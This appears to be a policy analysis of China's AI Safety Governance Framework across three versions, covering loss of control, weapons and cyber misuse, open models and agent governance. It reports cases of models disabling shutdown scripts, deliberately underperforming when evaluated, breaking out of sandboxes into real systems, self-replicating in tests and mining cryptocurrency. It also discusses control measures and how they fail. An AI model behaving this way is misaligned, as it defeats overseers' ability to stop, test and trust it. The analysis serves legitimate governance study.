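| Emergencies | "Emergency management and control measures" for AI in key sectors | "Circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" |

The 2024 scenario combines self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test, with acquiring resources and self-copying, which testers can look for in models today. A program does not need self-awareness to copy itself onto another server. TC260 put all of these in one sentence under a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future", without estimating their likelihood or ranking their urgency, which makes the testable behaviours seem as remote as self-awareness.

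TC260 cited no experiment in that passage, but the ideas were already circulating in China. In July 2024 Xinhua had published an article about AI agents that deceive people, get around safety measures and escape control. The article drew on a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Yao is one of China's most prominent computer scientists. TC260 most likely took its scenario from this shared international literature.

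Version 2.0's mention of a sudden leap in AI abilities has consequences for testing. Developers can test each new model and stop when the results become worrying if abilities rise gradually, but if abilities can jump, a model may pass one test and be dangerous by the next. Regulators would then want controls in place before anyone had seen a warning sign, and would want developers to test during training as well as before launch. The emergency controls in version 2.0 fit the first of these needs.

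Those controls also fill an obvious gap in version 1.0. In that version's closing table, TC260 listed only one technical measure against uncontrollable AI, which was that AI used in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health should have efficient emergency controls. It listed the same measure against the risk that AI upsets "traditional social order". The measure would not apply if an unreleased model in a company's laboratory began to copy itself to outside servers, because the company would not be using the model in any of those sectors. Concordia AI wrote at the time that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks".

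A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when some condition is met, while one-click control lets a person stop it by hand. Both are more concrete than "emergency management", but they work only while the system runs on machines its operator controls, and only if the operator notices the trouble in time. They would be of little use against a copy on someone else's server, which is the first thing one would expect from a system that replicates itself and gathers resources. To deal with that case, developers would have to find these tendencies before the system could act on them.

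Version 1.0 of the Framework had four principles, on prudence, agile regulation, combining technology with management, and international openness. Version 2.0 added 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control [*shikong*]"), which makes preventing *shikong* one of the Framework's general aims. People who draft standards use such principles to decide what a standard is for, so the change gives them a reason to include human control, though it does not specify what kind. In 2025 the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University looked for a Chinese definition of *shikong* in the context of AI and found none. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two senses: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose their ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that gives wrong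 answers could count as out of control in the first sense even if its owner can still switch it off.

The 2025 revision gave human control more prominence. The 2024 framework included it as advice to users in key sectors, such as a ministry or hospital that had bought an AI product. The revision put it at the top of a new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", and applied it to "critical stages of AI systems", which extends it towards the people who design those systems. According to China Daily, the appendix also calls for AI to be aligned with human values.

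However, an official can hold the final say and still approve everything an AI system recommends. Wen Ping raised a similar worry in the *Qiushi* essay, that people would submit to algorithms. In its 2024 advice, TC260 asked users in key sectors to record when staff rejected an AI decision and to analyse the disagreements. Such a log would show whether staff ever overruled the system.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

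Sheehan and Singer count the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that show a "significant evolution" in version 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language commentary that the revision had brought existential risks into policy considerations. He named AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

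The 2024 framework covered both dangers. TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill that "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In some ways this description is more precise than the 2025 revision's, because it lists the steps from designing a weapon to using it and specifies that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

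Version 2.0 adds a warning that extremists and terrorists might obtain the knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities". In retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to write an answer. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgment that modern AI inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

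The Tsinghua glossary helps explain why the drafters called this misuse a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge. In ordinary Chinese, controlling something includes keeping it within bounds, so the term can cover the spread of such knowledge to terrorists.

Version 2.0 updated its description of the risk but left one safeguard almost unchanged. It calls for excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, in nearly the same words TC260 used in 2024. Removing such data may reduce a model's knowledge of weapons, but it does not stop the model from looking up a document and explaining it to the user. Preventing that requires other defences, such as limiting which documents the model can reach or having it refuse to help once it has found them.

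Version 1.0 also placed the data measure oddly, connecting it in the closing table with poisoned training data and data leaks but not with weapons misuse. For weapons misuse, TC260 proposed instead that providers cut features people might abuse and that someone trace what an AI system is finally used for. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both, at least in part, because it knows its customers and sees their requests.

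Cyberattacks appear twice in TC260's 2024 list. One entry covers attackers who use AI to find software weaknesses, crack passwords, write malicious code or send fraudulent emails. The other, in the passage on weapons, covers AI-designed "cyber weapons" that can strike many targets by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.

The framework was less successful in responding to attackers who use AI. Its closing table prescribes a mechanism that prevents outsiders from tampering with the model, which protects the model from hackers but does not protect a power company from a hacker who uses one. The mismatch probably arose because a cybersecurity committee, which usually defends computer systems from interference, treated the AI system as a new system to defend.

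SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer list nothing about AI-assisted hacking among the main changes in version 2.0, though they do draw attention to weapons and open models. Cyber-capable models became prominent in Chinese policy a year later.

### Open models

TC260's 2024 framework listed the risk that a flaw in a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for many uses, would pass to the products built on it. To address inherited flaws, it again recommended protection against tampering and leaks, which does little for a company that downloads a model already containing the flaw. The policy chapter recommended open-source release as a way to make China's supply of AI technology more secure. The framework did not mention the risk that somebody might deliberately retrain an open model to do harm.

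The 2025 revision addresses deliberate misuse, stating that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It also expands on an earlier point about defects that spread and grow as others adapt a model. Sheehan and Singer describe this as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. That is accurate for misuse of open models, which version 1.0 did not discuss, but needs qualifying for inherited defects, because version 1.0 already contained the basic idea.

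The warning was a departure for a government that had generally supported open models and whose companies were releasing many of them. The accompanying countermeasure was only that the assessment of flaws that spread from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The measure also does not address deliberate misuse. Assessing flaws could help an honest developer avoid a defective model, but a criminal who wants a malicious one has no reason to do it. Those who decide whether to publish the weights could limit such misuse, but the measure does not cover their decision.

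The emergency controls in version 2.0 also do not work on published weights, and neither does the older proposal to trace end use, because a developer who publishes weights has no list of the people who run them.

Some Chinese experts went further than the Framework. A 2025 article in *Science* defended the existing exemptions for open-source models as good for innovation, but it also recognised "extreme risks" from misuse and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, AI Safety in China reports. Its signatories included the lead drafters of two proposals for a Chinese AI law and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek employee's involvement is notable because the company's reputation rests heavily on open release.

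### How specific the countermeasures are

To follow the Framework, a developer would need to know when each measure applies, how to tell whether it has worked, and who is responsible for it. The next table covers these points for the measures most closely related to loss of control and misuse. The rows for version 2.0 are based on the wording that Sheehan and Singer quote.

| Measure | Version | When it applies | Test of success | Who is responsible |
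|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | 1.0 | Use in key sectors | None | Developers, providers and users together |
| Registration of powerful systems | 1.0 | Above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity | None | The authorities, by implication |
| Regular safety tests | 1.0 | "Regularly" | Developers choose their own | Developers |
| Monitoring and incident reports | 1.0 | While a service is running | None | Service providers |
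| No weapons data in training | 1.0 and 2.0 | During the selection of data | None | In 1.0, developers, providers and users together; in 2.0, not named |
| Human final say | 2.0 | "Critical stages" | None | Not named |
| Circuit breakers, one-click control | 2.0 | "Extreme situations" | None | Not named |
| Stronger assessment of open models | 2.0 | Not stated | None | Not named |

The registration proposal is the most interesting entry because it would single out the most capable systems whatever their use, which is where many foreign proposals for regulating frontier AI also start. TC260 said these systems should have safety protection from design through testing to maintenance. But it gave neither a numerical threshold nor a method for setting one, so no company could know whether its model was covered.

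TC260 gave developers more detail about how to test than about what to test for. It told them to define objectives, build varied sets of test data, combine manual with automated checks, use sandboxes (isolated environments in which a system can do no damage) and write reports with proposals for improvement. A company could use these methods to look for self-replication, but it would also be following the instructions if it tested only for bias and hallucination.

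TC260 can write precise tests. Its requirements for generative AI services, published seven months before version 1.0, specify the number of questions and the pass rate for forbidden content. It is partly excusable that version 1.0 is less precise, because checking a chatbot's answer is much easier than deciding whether an AI system would try to escape. Still, researchers in China were making progress on the harder problem. In a 2025 paper, a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a surge in demand on the system or a cut to its resources. The team divided the process into four steps: the model recognises that its situation calls for action, forms an intention to replicate, makes the copy and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. More than half of the models showed what the researchers called a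 tendency to "uncontrolled self-replication", according to AI Safety in China.

Such scenarios are artificial, and a tendency in a test does not show that a model would copy itself in normal use. But the work does identify steps toward self-replication that can be measured. A standards committee could turn the four steps into a required test, decide how far a model may get and tell developers what to do when one gets further. The Framework's self-replication clause names the risk but sets no test, limit or required response.

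Version 2.0 calls for an "AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer consider this one of its notable recommendations, because the measurement of AI risk is immature everywhere and, in their judgement, China's evaluations for frontier risks lag behind those of the United States. The recommendation gives little detail on which tests the system would include.

### How experts read the revision

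Chinese commentators presented the revision as a large step. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, describes a move from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI throughout its life cycle. The newsletter Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual". This somewhat overstates the change. One of the newsletter's examples of the added detail is a way to return to an earlier version of a model, but TC260 had already recommended this to developers in 2024. The stop mechanisms are a better example of the detail added in version 2.0.

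Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the revision a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. In his view, the Framework's core aim had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. According to China Daily, he also said the Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

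No speech by Xi up to July 2026 mentioned human survival in connection with AI. The phrase appeared on the CAC's own website, which shows only that the regulator was comfortable with the subject, or at least did not object to an outside expert raising it. Chinese agencies commonly publish expert commentaries alongside a new document to explain and promote it, and a commentator in that position is unlikely to call the document a minor update. Wang also worked at one of the places in China where researchers were studying self-replication, so he may have given the clause more weight than a typical official would. Sheehan and Singer similarly caution that Hong's commentary is useful for learning how influential scholars understand the text but is an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

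They first consider whom the Framework was written for. If it were mainly for foreigners, readers could treat it as diplomacy and discount it as a guide to domestic policy. Some evidence does point to a foreign audience. TC260 tied version 1.0 to an international initiative, both versions have official English translations, and version 2.0 encourages countries to share information about AI threats.

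Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. They point out that the CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and that China used the UN meetings to present a different, vaguer document on helping other countries adopt AI. Their main evidence is that Chinese standards bodies had acted on version 1.0. This is the strongest argument, because an English translation takes little effort and there can be many reasons for choosing a venue.

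Sheehan and Singer regard the Framework as a possible preview of regulation, but Geopolitechs sees the annual updates differently. It says that after the 2023 rules on generative AI, the CAC became cautious about issuing new binding laws and kept its influence over AI by working through TC260. On this account, the Framework could also be a way for the regulator to stay active while it holds off on binding rules. The two readings are compatible, because an agency can prepare rules while postponing them, but they lead to different expectations about how soon the law will require action on any of the listed risks.

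The CAC's announcement attributes the revision to rapid progress in AI technology and its applications. Sheehan and Singer mention the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These developments are reasons to expect new dangers, but neither account attributes the revision to a test or incident in which someone observed one.

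### Does a non-binding list matter?

A sceptic could argue that frontier risks are easy to add to a list of nearly thirty, so their inclusion does not show that they are a priority. Sheehan and Singer do not expect extreme risks to displace the control of political content, which has driven China's binding AI rules so far. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank also accepted in a later report that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

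Chinese standards bodies are often said to use such lists as a work plan. TC260 took four months to produce a draft catalogue of standards for implementing version 1.0, and Concordia AI reported in early 2025 that frontier risks had entered technical standards plans. Within ten days of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. A system's level of intelligence is one of the three factors in the grading scheme, so such a standard could treat more capable models more strictly.

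Supporters of this reply can most easily point to labels for AI-generated content. TC260 called for labelling standards in version 1.0, and binding requirements were in force a year later. But the CAC published its draft labelling rules, which built on a 2023 technical standard, just five days after version 1.0 appeared, so officials must have been working on labels well before TC260 put them in the Framework. The case shows that the Framework can be a guide to what regulators are preparing, but it is weaker evidence that an entry in the Framework causes a standard to be created.

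TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies are a better test, because they came out only a week after version 2.0 and dealt with a subject close to loss of control. In 2024 TC260 had called for emergency plans, drills and a system for reporting incidents. It supplied much of this in the guidelines, issued on 22 September 2025. It set four levels of severity, asked companies to form response teams and monitor their systems, and described when to suspend a service, retrain a model or notify the regulators. For a company that had made no preparations, the guidelines were far more useful than the Framework's general advice.

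Yet the guidelines cover only harmful content, problems with data, and attacks on AI systems. An AI system that tells users how to hack counts as a content incident. The example of a top-level emergency is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. TC260 wrote the guidelines to turn the Framework's call for emergency planning into instructions, but it left out loss of control, including the scenario in which an AI system resists being stopped, and all dangerous misuse apart from hacking. The same procedures could still serve for frontier risks later on, as AI Safety in China points out, because a company that can suspend a service quickly has an advantage in any emergency.

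TC260 had earlier mentioned self-replication in its technical document of February 2024, but the draft national standard that followed in May did not specify long-term risks. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI noted that the committee then wrote extensively about frontier risks in Framework 1.0, and said it remained to be seen whether they would enter the final standards. The final version of the May draft, released in 2025, does not mention self-replication. By then TC260 had twice included extreme risks in a broad document and omitted them, or nearly so, from a more practical one.

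There may be a good reason for this. Drafters can write useful instructions about leaked data because companies have dealt with many leaks, but they have much less to go on with an AI system that escapes. On this view, drafters need better tests before they can improve the frontier entries, and sceptics are judging those entries too early. The argument becomes less persuasive as tests become available, and some were already available in 2025.

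Version 1.0 gave guidance on misuse, in the form of a few measures for developers and providers. On AI escaping control, it barely went beyond a statement, because the one measure it assigned did not cover the systems most likely to escape. Version 2.0 added guidance on that risk, calling for humans to have authority over final decisions and a way to stop the system. Neither version created a binding duty. At the end of 2025, no rule required Chinese companies that trained and released powerful models to test whether those models would copy themselves.

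## The third version of the framework, September 2026

TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, two months after Xi's WAIC speech. The earlier versions described AI escaping human control as a possibility. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes what some models have reportedly done already: refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken out of a test environment into real systems.

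The framework was released in Jinan at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 again worked under CAC guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Assurance Centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part.

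The text draws on Xi's WAIC speech, a diplomatic address given within the previous two months. The preface presents the document as a search for the right answers to the four "questions of the age", an allusion to the questions that opened the speech. The principle on preventing loss of control repeats, as domestic guidance, almost all of his proposal for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

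### The preface and self-improving AI

TC260 opens the third version by describing a year of technical progress. Models had become better at reasoning, planning long tasks and handling long contexts, and products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents had brought these abilities to ordinary users. TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it.

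The preface then states that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more sophisticated, so the old balance between attack and defence may no longer hold. It adds that closer links between AI and machines allow failures in computer networks to cause physical damage.

The third version of the framework ends by saying that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will "exceed human prediction and control". In 2024 TC260 had placed uncontrollable AI "in the future", but the 2026 version describes one of the main routes to it as already under way.

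The wording is close to the warning that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, gave at WAIC in 2025. TC260 does not credit him, and two writers could easily come up with such a phrase independently. The idea was also circulating among Chinese safety researchers by then. At WAIC in July 2026, Concordia AI presented its monitoring of 47 frontier models, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 summarised in *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). Concordia AI reported that models could find software vulnerabilities on their own, that AI had begun to improve itself recursively, and that agents were entering the software of banks, hospitals and factories. Each of these concerns has a counterpart in the preface.

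The passage on self-improvement is nevertheless vague. It does not distinguish AI that helps human researchers write code, which is common, from AI that chooses and runs the research itself. It also gives no indicator of how far the process has gone and no point at which a developer should pause, so a company could satisfy the call for "attention and vigilance" without changing how it works.

TC260 gives development and security equal weight but, in the same sentence, makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Preventing risk is the "starting point" and the goal. The 2024 version paired the same aims, but self-improving AI makes them harder to reconcile. If AI speeds up its own development, promoting that development also promotes the trend that officials are supposed to watch.

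TC260 proposes governance that "runs alongside" the technology (随行伴跑), observing it and adjusting quickly. Neither the preface nor the principles suggest that anyone should slow down. This approach works if the regulator can keep pace. Concordia AI said at WAIC that AI had cut some cycles of hypothesis, experiment and analysis from years to days, leaving people far less time for review. Revising the framework once a year would be slow by comparison, though three versions in three years is fast for a standards committee.

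### Deception of evaluators and resistance to shutdown

OhmyNews reported that version 3.0 discusses real cases of models that cheated evaluations and refused orders to shut down. The Framework itself includes these cases in a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", which supports a new entry on models whose behaviour departs from what people expect.

In that entry, TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards, and may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The box gives three examples. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models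 trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in their environment to break isolation and intrude into real external systems.

TC260 attributes the cases to "relevant industry reports" and names no model, company or date, so readers cannot check how artificial the tests were or how often the behaviour occurred. The last example closely matches the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a model repository. Two weeks before the Framework came out, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Since the CAC guided the drafting, the incidents very probably shaped the box.

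The framework concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations. The problem with evaluations matters most for regulation. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above a set level in a test of hacking ability, a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed would avoid those safeguards, and people would wrongly take its low score as a sign of safety. Testers would need ways to detect such underperformance before they could rely on the result. China's filing process for generative AI, which mostly checks a model's answers to a bank of questions, was not designed for models that behave differently when tested.

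TC260 also reclassified these behaviours. Version 3.0 lists deception, unauthorised access and refusal of instructions as "inherent" risks, alongside hallucinations and weak safeguards. Version 1.0 had placed its warning signs, such as gathering resources, in a scenario about the future. Version 3.0 treats several of them as present defects in models, but its introduction to the risk categories still describes AI's escape from human control as a "derivative" risk that "may even" arise from the technology's wider effects.

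The change also affects how to interpret Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks at WAIC in July. Older versions of the Framework gave little reason to think that "inherent" risks included runaway behaviour. The September 2026 version does include it, at least in TC260's usage, but this cannot settle what Xi meant because the text did not exist when he spoke.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
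|---|---|---|
| Principle on loss of control | "Preventing loss of control" as a general aim (2025) | The same aim, with the behaviour of agents as the leading example |
| Dangerous behaviour | Acquiring resources, self-copying, seeking power, trying to seize control (2024) | Unauthorised access, evading safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities, refusing instructions |
| Cyberattacks | People use AI to find weaknesses, write malicious code or build cyber weapons (2024) | The same danger, plus agents that attack on their own initiative |
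| Open models | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" (2025) | Users can remove safeguards, and no one can repair every copy |

Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, says China's framework recognises that AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. That summary fits the 2024 scenario. The newer entry on model behaviour is less dramatic but more useful to testers, because it is easier to check whether a model edits a shutdown script than to tell when it has begun to seek power.

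TC260 criticises the safeguards of both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly inspect. Others can remove the safeguards from an open model, and a later fix will not reach every copy. TC260 thus comes close to admitting that the emergency stops in version 2.0 cannot work once a model's weights are published.

### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

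Version 3.0 gives AI's effect on cybersecurity its own group of entries. The first is about misuse by attackers, who can now use instructions in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack, or even build and spread an autonomous cyber weapon. The next is that defences relying on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail altogether against an opponent that adapts. TC260 adds that uneven AI progress could upset the balance of cyber capabilities, presumably between countries as well as companies.

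In the remaining entry, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack without anyone ordering it. According to the framework, a severe case could cause a widespread incident without warning. A second box explains that developers give agents access to networks and files and the ability to run programs, so a fault in an agent's reasoning can turn directly into action if its isolation and monitoring are weak. The box also cites research and tests in which advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments.

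This entry combines misuse and loss of control, which policy usually treats separately. Defences against misuse are designed to identify malicious users, whom a provider can warn or cut off, as China's 2023 rules require. When an agent attacks a system while doing a legitimate task, the user has done nothing wrong and may not know about the attack, so the provider has to monitor the agent's actions instead of the user's intentions.

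Weapons are less prominent in the opening of version 3.0. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had singled out version 2.0's passage on weapons knowledge, but the 3.0 preface does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and uses cyberattacks as its example of dangerous capability. This is a change of emphasis and does not mean that Beijing had lost interest in weapons. The principles also call for work on common norms for AI's "catastrophic risks", a term broad enough to cover weapons and runaway systems, and they list threats to "human survival and development" among the risks that require timely action. A commentator on the CAC's website had mentioned human survival a year earlier when explaining version 2.0, and version 3.0 includes the phrase in the official text.

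### Grading an AI system's risk

Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading AI systems by risk, so that regulators can ask more of dangerous systems than of harmless ones. The criteria are the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. OhmyNews reports five risk levels and lists them among the additions in version 3.0, but the grading principles date from version 2.0, as SESEC recorded in 2025. According to OhmyNews, the Framework is meant to guide national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally each company's own grading.

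To see how the criteria work, suppose a network of twelve hospitals uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent watches for faults, installs updates, restarts machines and deletes old files, mostly at night and without waiting for a person's approval.

The assessor starts with the scenario. The servers hold patient records, laboratory results and operating schedules. Losing access to them for a few hours could delay treatment, and a deleted record might be permanently lost. The agent therefore scores high on this criterion, although it never makes a medical decision.

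The next measure is the level of intelligence, on which a simple script that restarts a server when its memory is full would score low. This agent interprets a fault, makes a plan, chooses its tools and carries the plan out. Its operators want it because it can also find solutions they never considered, but this means they cannot predict everything it will do.

The last criterion is scale. The agent works on all twelve hospitals at once, so one mistaken update could bring them all down. HK01 reported that Jeff Wu, a research engineer at Anthropic, made a similar point at WAIC. He said that human drivers are dangerous but do not all hit pedestrians at the same moment, while a single software update could cause failures in many cars.

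The agent scores high on all three criteria and belongs at or near the top of the five levels. The principles give no weights for combining the scores, so the exact level is a judgement. Another assessor might place it one step lower because twelve hospitals are few compared with the users of a national payment system.

The hospitals could lower the grade by changing the design. The table compares three versions of the agent, and the last column is also an illustration.

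| Version of the agent | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads fault reports and drafts advice for staff | Hospital servers, but no power to change them | Analyses, does not act | One hospital | Towards the bottom |
| Installs updates after a person agrees | Can interrupt hospital services | Plans and acts, with a check | One hospital | Around the middle |
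| Works alone at night | Can interrupt services and destroy records | Plans and acts by itself | Twelve hospitals | At or near the top |

A law firm's Mondaq article advising on the May 2026 agent guidelines, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, gave a similar ranking. It suggested four classes for a company's internal use, from agents that only read and summarise documents to agents that make payments, give medical advice or change production systems. The full version of the hospital agent would fall into the highest class, for which the firm recommends stricter approval, testing before launch and continuous monitoring.

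The criteria suit AI in use better than AI in development. A powerful model still in training has no users and no application, so it would score close to zero on scenario and scale, and only its intelligence could raise the grade. Yet a model that breaks out of its test environment, as described in TC260's own box, may do so before release. The framework lists "and other dimensions" after the three criteria, so a standard for frontier models could also count, for example, a model's internet access during testing.

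### An agent's life from registration to retirement

TC260 gave agents a separate appendix, which takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. The main list of risks also treats agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, separately for the first time. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in a state television interview, which the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said earlier digital technology mostly brought information about the physical world into computers, whereas what an agent does inside a computer can now affect the physical world.

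According to OhmyNews, the appendix covers each stage of an organisation's use of an agent, from deployment to removal. The hospital agent illustrates the purpose of each stage.

Before the agent starts, the network gives it an identity that no other agent or person shares. If ten agents used one administrator's account and a file disappeared, no one could tell from the logs which of them had deleted it. A separate identity also makes an impostor easier to notice. TC260 lists stolen credentials and impersonation among the risks of agents, and China has already issued a technical document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

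The agent then receives only the permissions its work requires. It needs to restart servers and install updates, but not to open patients' records. The law firm writing on Mondaq would also limit access by task and time, and stop an agent from automatically passing all its permissions to other agents it calls on for help.

Least privilege is probably the most valuable of these controls because it limits the damage to what an agent can reach, regardless of why the agent goes wrong. The agent may have misread an instruction, received false data from a tool that an attacker had tampered with, or found a forbidden shortcut to its goal. Such failures already happen. HK01 mentions agents that changed system permissions at night and diverted server resources to mine cryptocurrency.

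A person has to approve high-risk operations before they run. At the hospitals, these would include deleting backups, changing permissions or updating every site at once. Approval takes time, and an administrator who receives fifty requests a night may soon accept them all. The law firm warns of this habit and advises companies to audit whether human approval has any effect.

When an organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and stops any processes the agent has left running. A hacker could use an old password that still works, and a forgotten process may keep changing files for months. Withdrawing credentials is also a second way to stop an agent that has disabled its shutdown script. The agent might keep running on its own machine, but it could no longer log in to others unless it had already created another account.

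OhmyNews compares these stages to hiring, delegation, approval and departure in a personnel department, and concludes that China has redefined the agent from a tool into a member of the organisation. The comparison is helpful, but the conclusion goes too far. Companies have long applied the same controls to ordinary software accounts without treating them as members of the organisation, although agents are new in being able to plan.

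All these controls depend on the permission system working. In some of the cases in TC260's first box, models exploited a flaw or a misconfiguration to get past this kind of barrier. An agent that is good at finding vulnerabilities therefore needs stronger isolation than its permissions would suggest, and someone to monitor it.

### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets companies test a new product under supervision, within agreed limits and with some relief from the usual rules. The Framework also uses the word "sandbox" for the technical sandboxes that models have escaped from, which have little in common with the legal kind. TC260 wants the regulatory sandbox to be "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" and to give companies room to make and correct mistakes with new technology. According to OhmyNews, the text provides for entry criteria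 in each sector and for conditions under which participants are exempt from liability.

In the hospital case, a health authority might let the agent manage one hospital's servers for six months, provided the hospital kept a manual backup and reported every fault. A hospital that kept to these terms would not face a penalty for a failed update. It would then have less reason to hide a dangerous fault, and the authority would learn about problems before the agent reached the other eleven hospitals.

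The sandbox works when the legal limits of a trial also contain the harm, as when a bad update at one hospital affects only that hospital. But an agent that reaches outside systems can cause harm beyond the trial, and an exemption would leave outsiders to bear the loss unless its terms excluded such cases. The sandbox is therefore better suited to testing applications than to finding out whether a frontier model will try to escape.

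### Export controls as an "inherent" risk

The inherent risks include models that deceive their evaluators and certain countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. Version 1.0 already included a complaint about the supply of chips in the same category, but OhmyNews considers the clause on cutting off supplies the most notable in the document.

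The clause fits badly with the category's definition. TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects and weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environments they run in. An American decision to stop selling a chip is not a technical defect or weakness. The entry makes sense only because TC260 sorted many risks by the component affected, which put chip defects and chip supply cutoffs under the same heading.

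As a result, an official who promises to take inherent risks seriously may mean a deceptive model, a biased data set or a trade dispute. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited Framework 3.0 in making such a promise the day after its release, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He also repeated Xi's call to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control.

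The list also includes illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and pressure on carbon targets. OhmyNews infers from the list that Americans fear technology that escapes humans, while China fears technology that disturbs the order of state and society. The length of the list supports this, but the September text also includes the kind of model behaviour that worries American safety researchers, and it grades systems partly by their intelligence. A more cautious reading is that TC260 has added those researchers' concerns to an older and wider agenda without saying which should come first.

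### Legal force and level of uptake

Wen, an academic speaking on state television, called the Framework a "yardstick" (标尺). His interviewer had described it as a guiding document and not a compulsory law. Wen agreed but added that regulators could use it to assess the companies they supervise, so companies should meet it first. He also thought that compliance would win customers' trust. In a longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that 3.0 drew "red lines" by spelling out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Because the Framework is not binding, these red lines carry no penalty of their own, but they would matter if an official handling a company's filing chose to apply them.

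In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another report from state television, two people from the drafting bodies described how supervision should develop. One of them, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, outlined a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. These outside checks would help catch bad results that a company overlooks or hides, but they would do less to catch a model that hides its abilities, because outside testers who use the same questions may get the same misleading answers.

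Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Assurance Centre, said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. He did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, the behaviours that the Framework had just described as challenges to evaluation itself.

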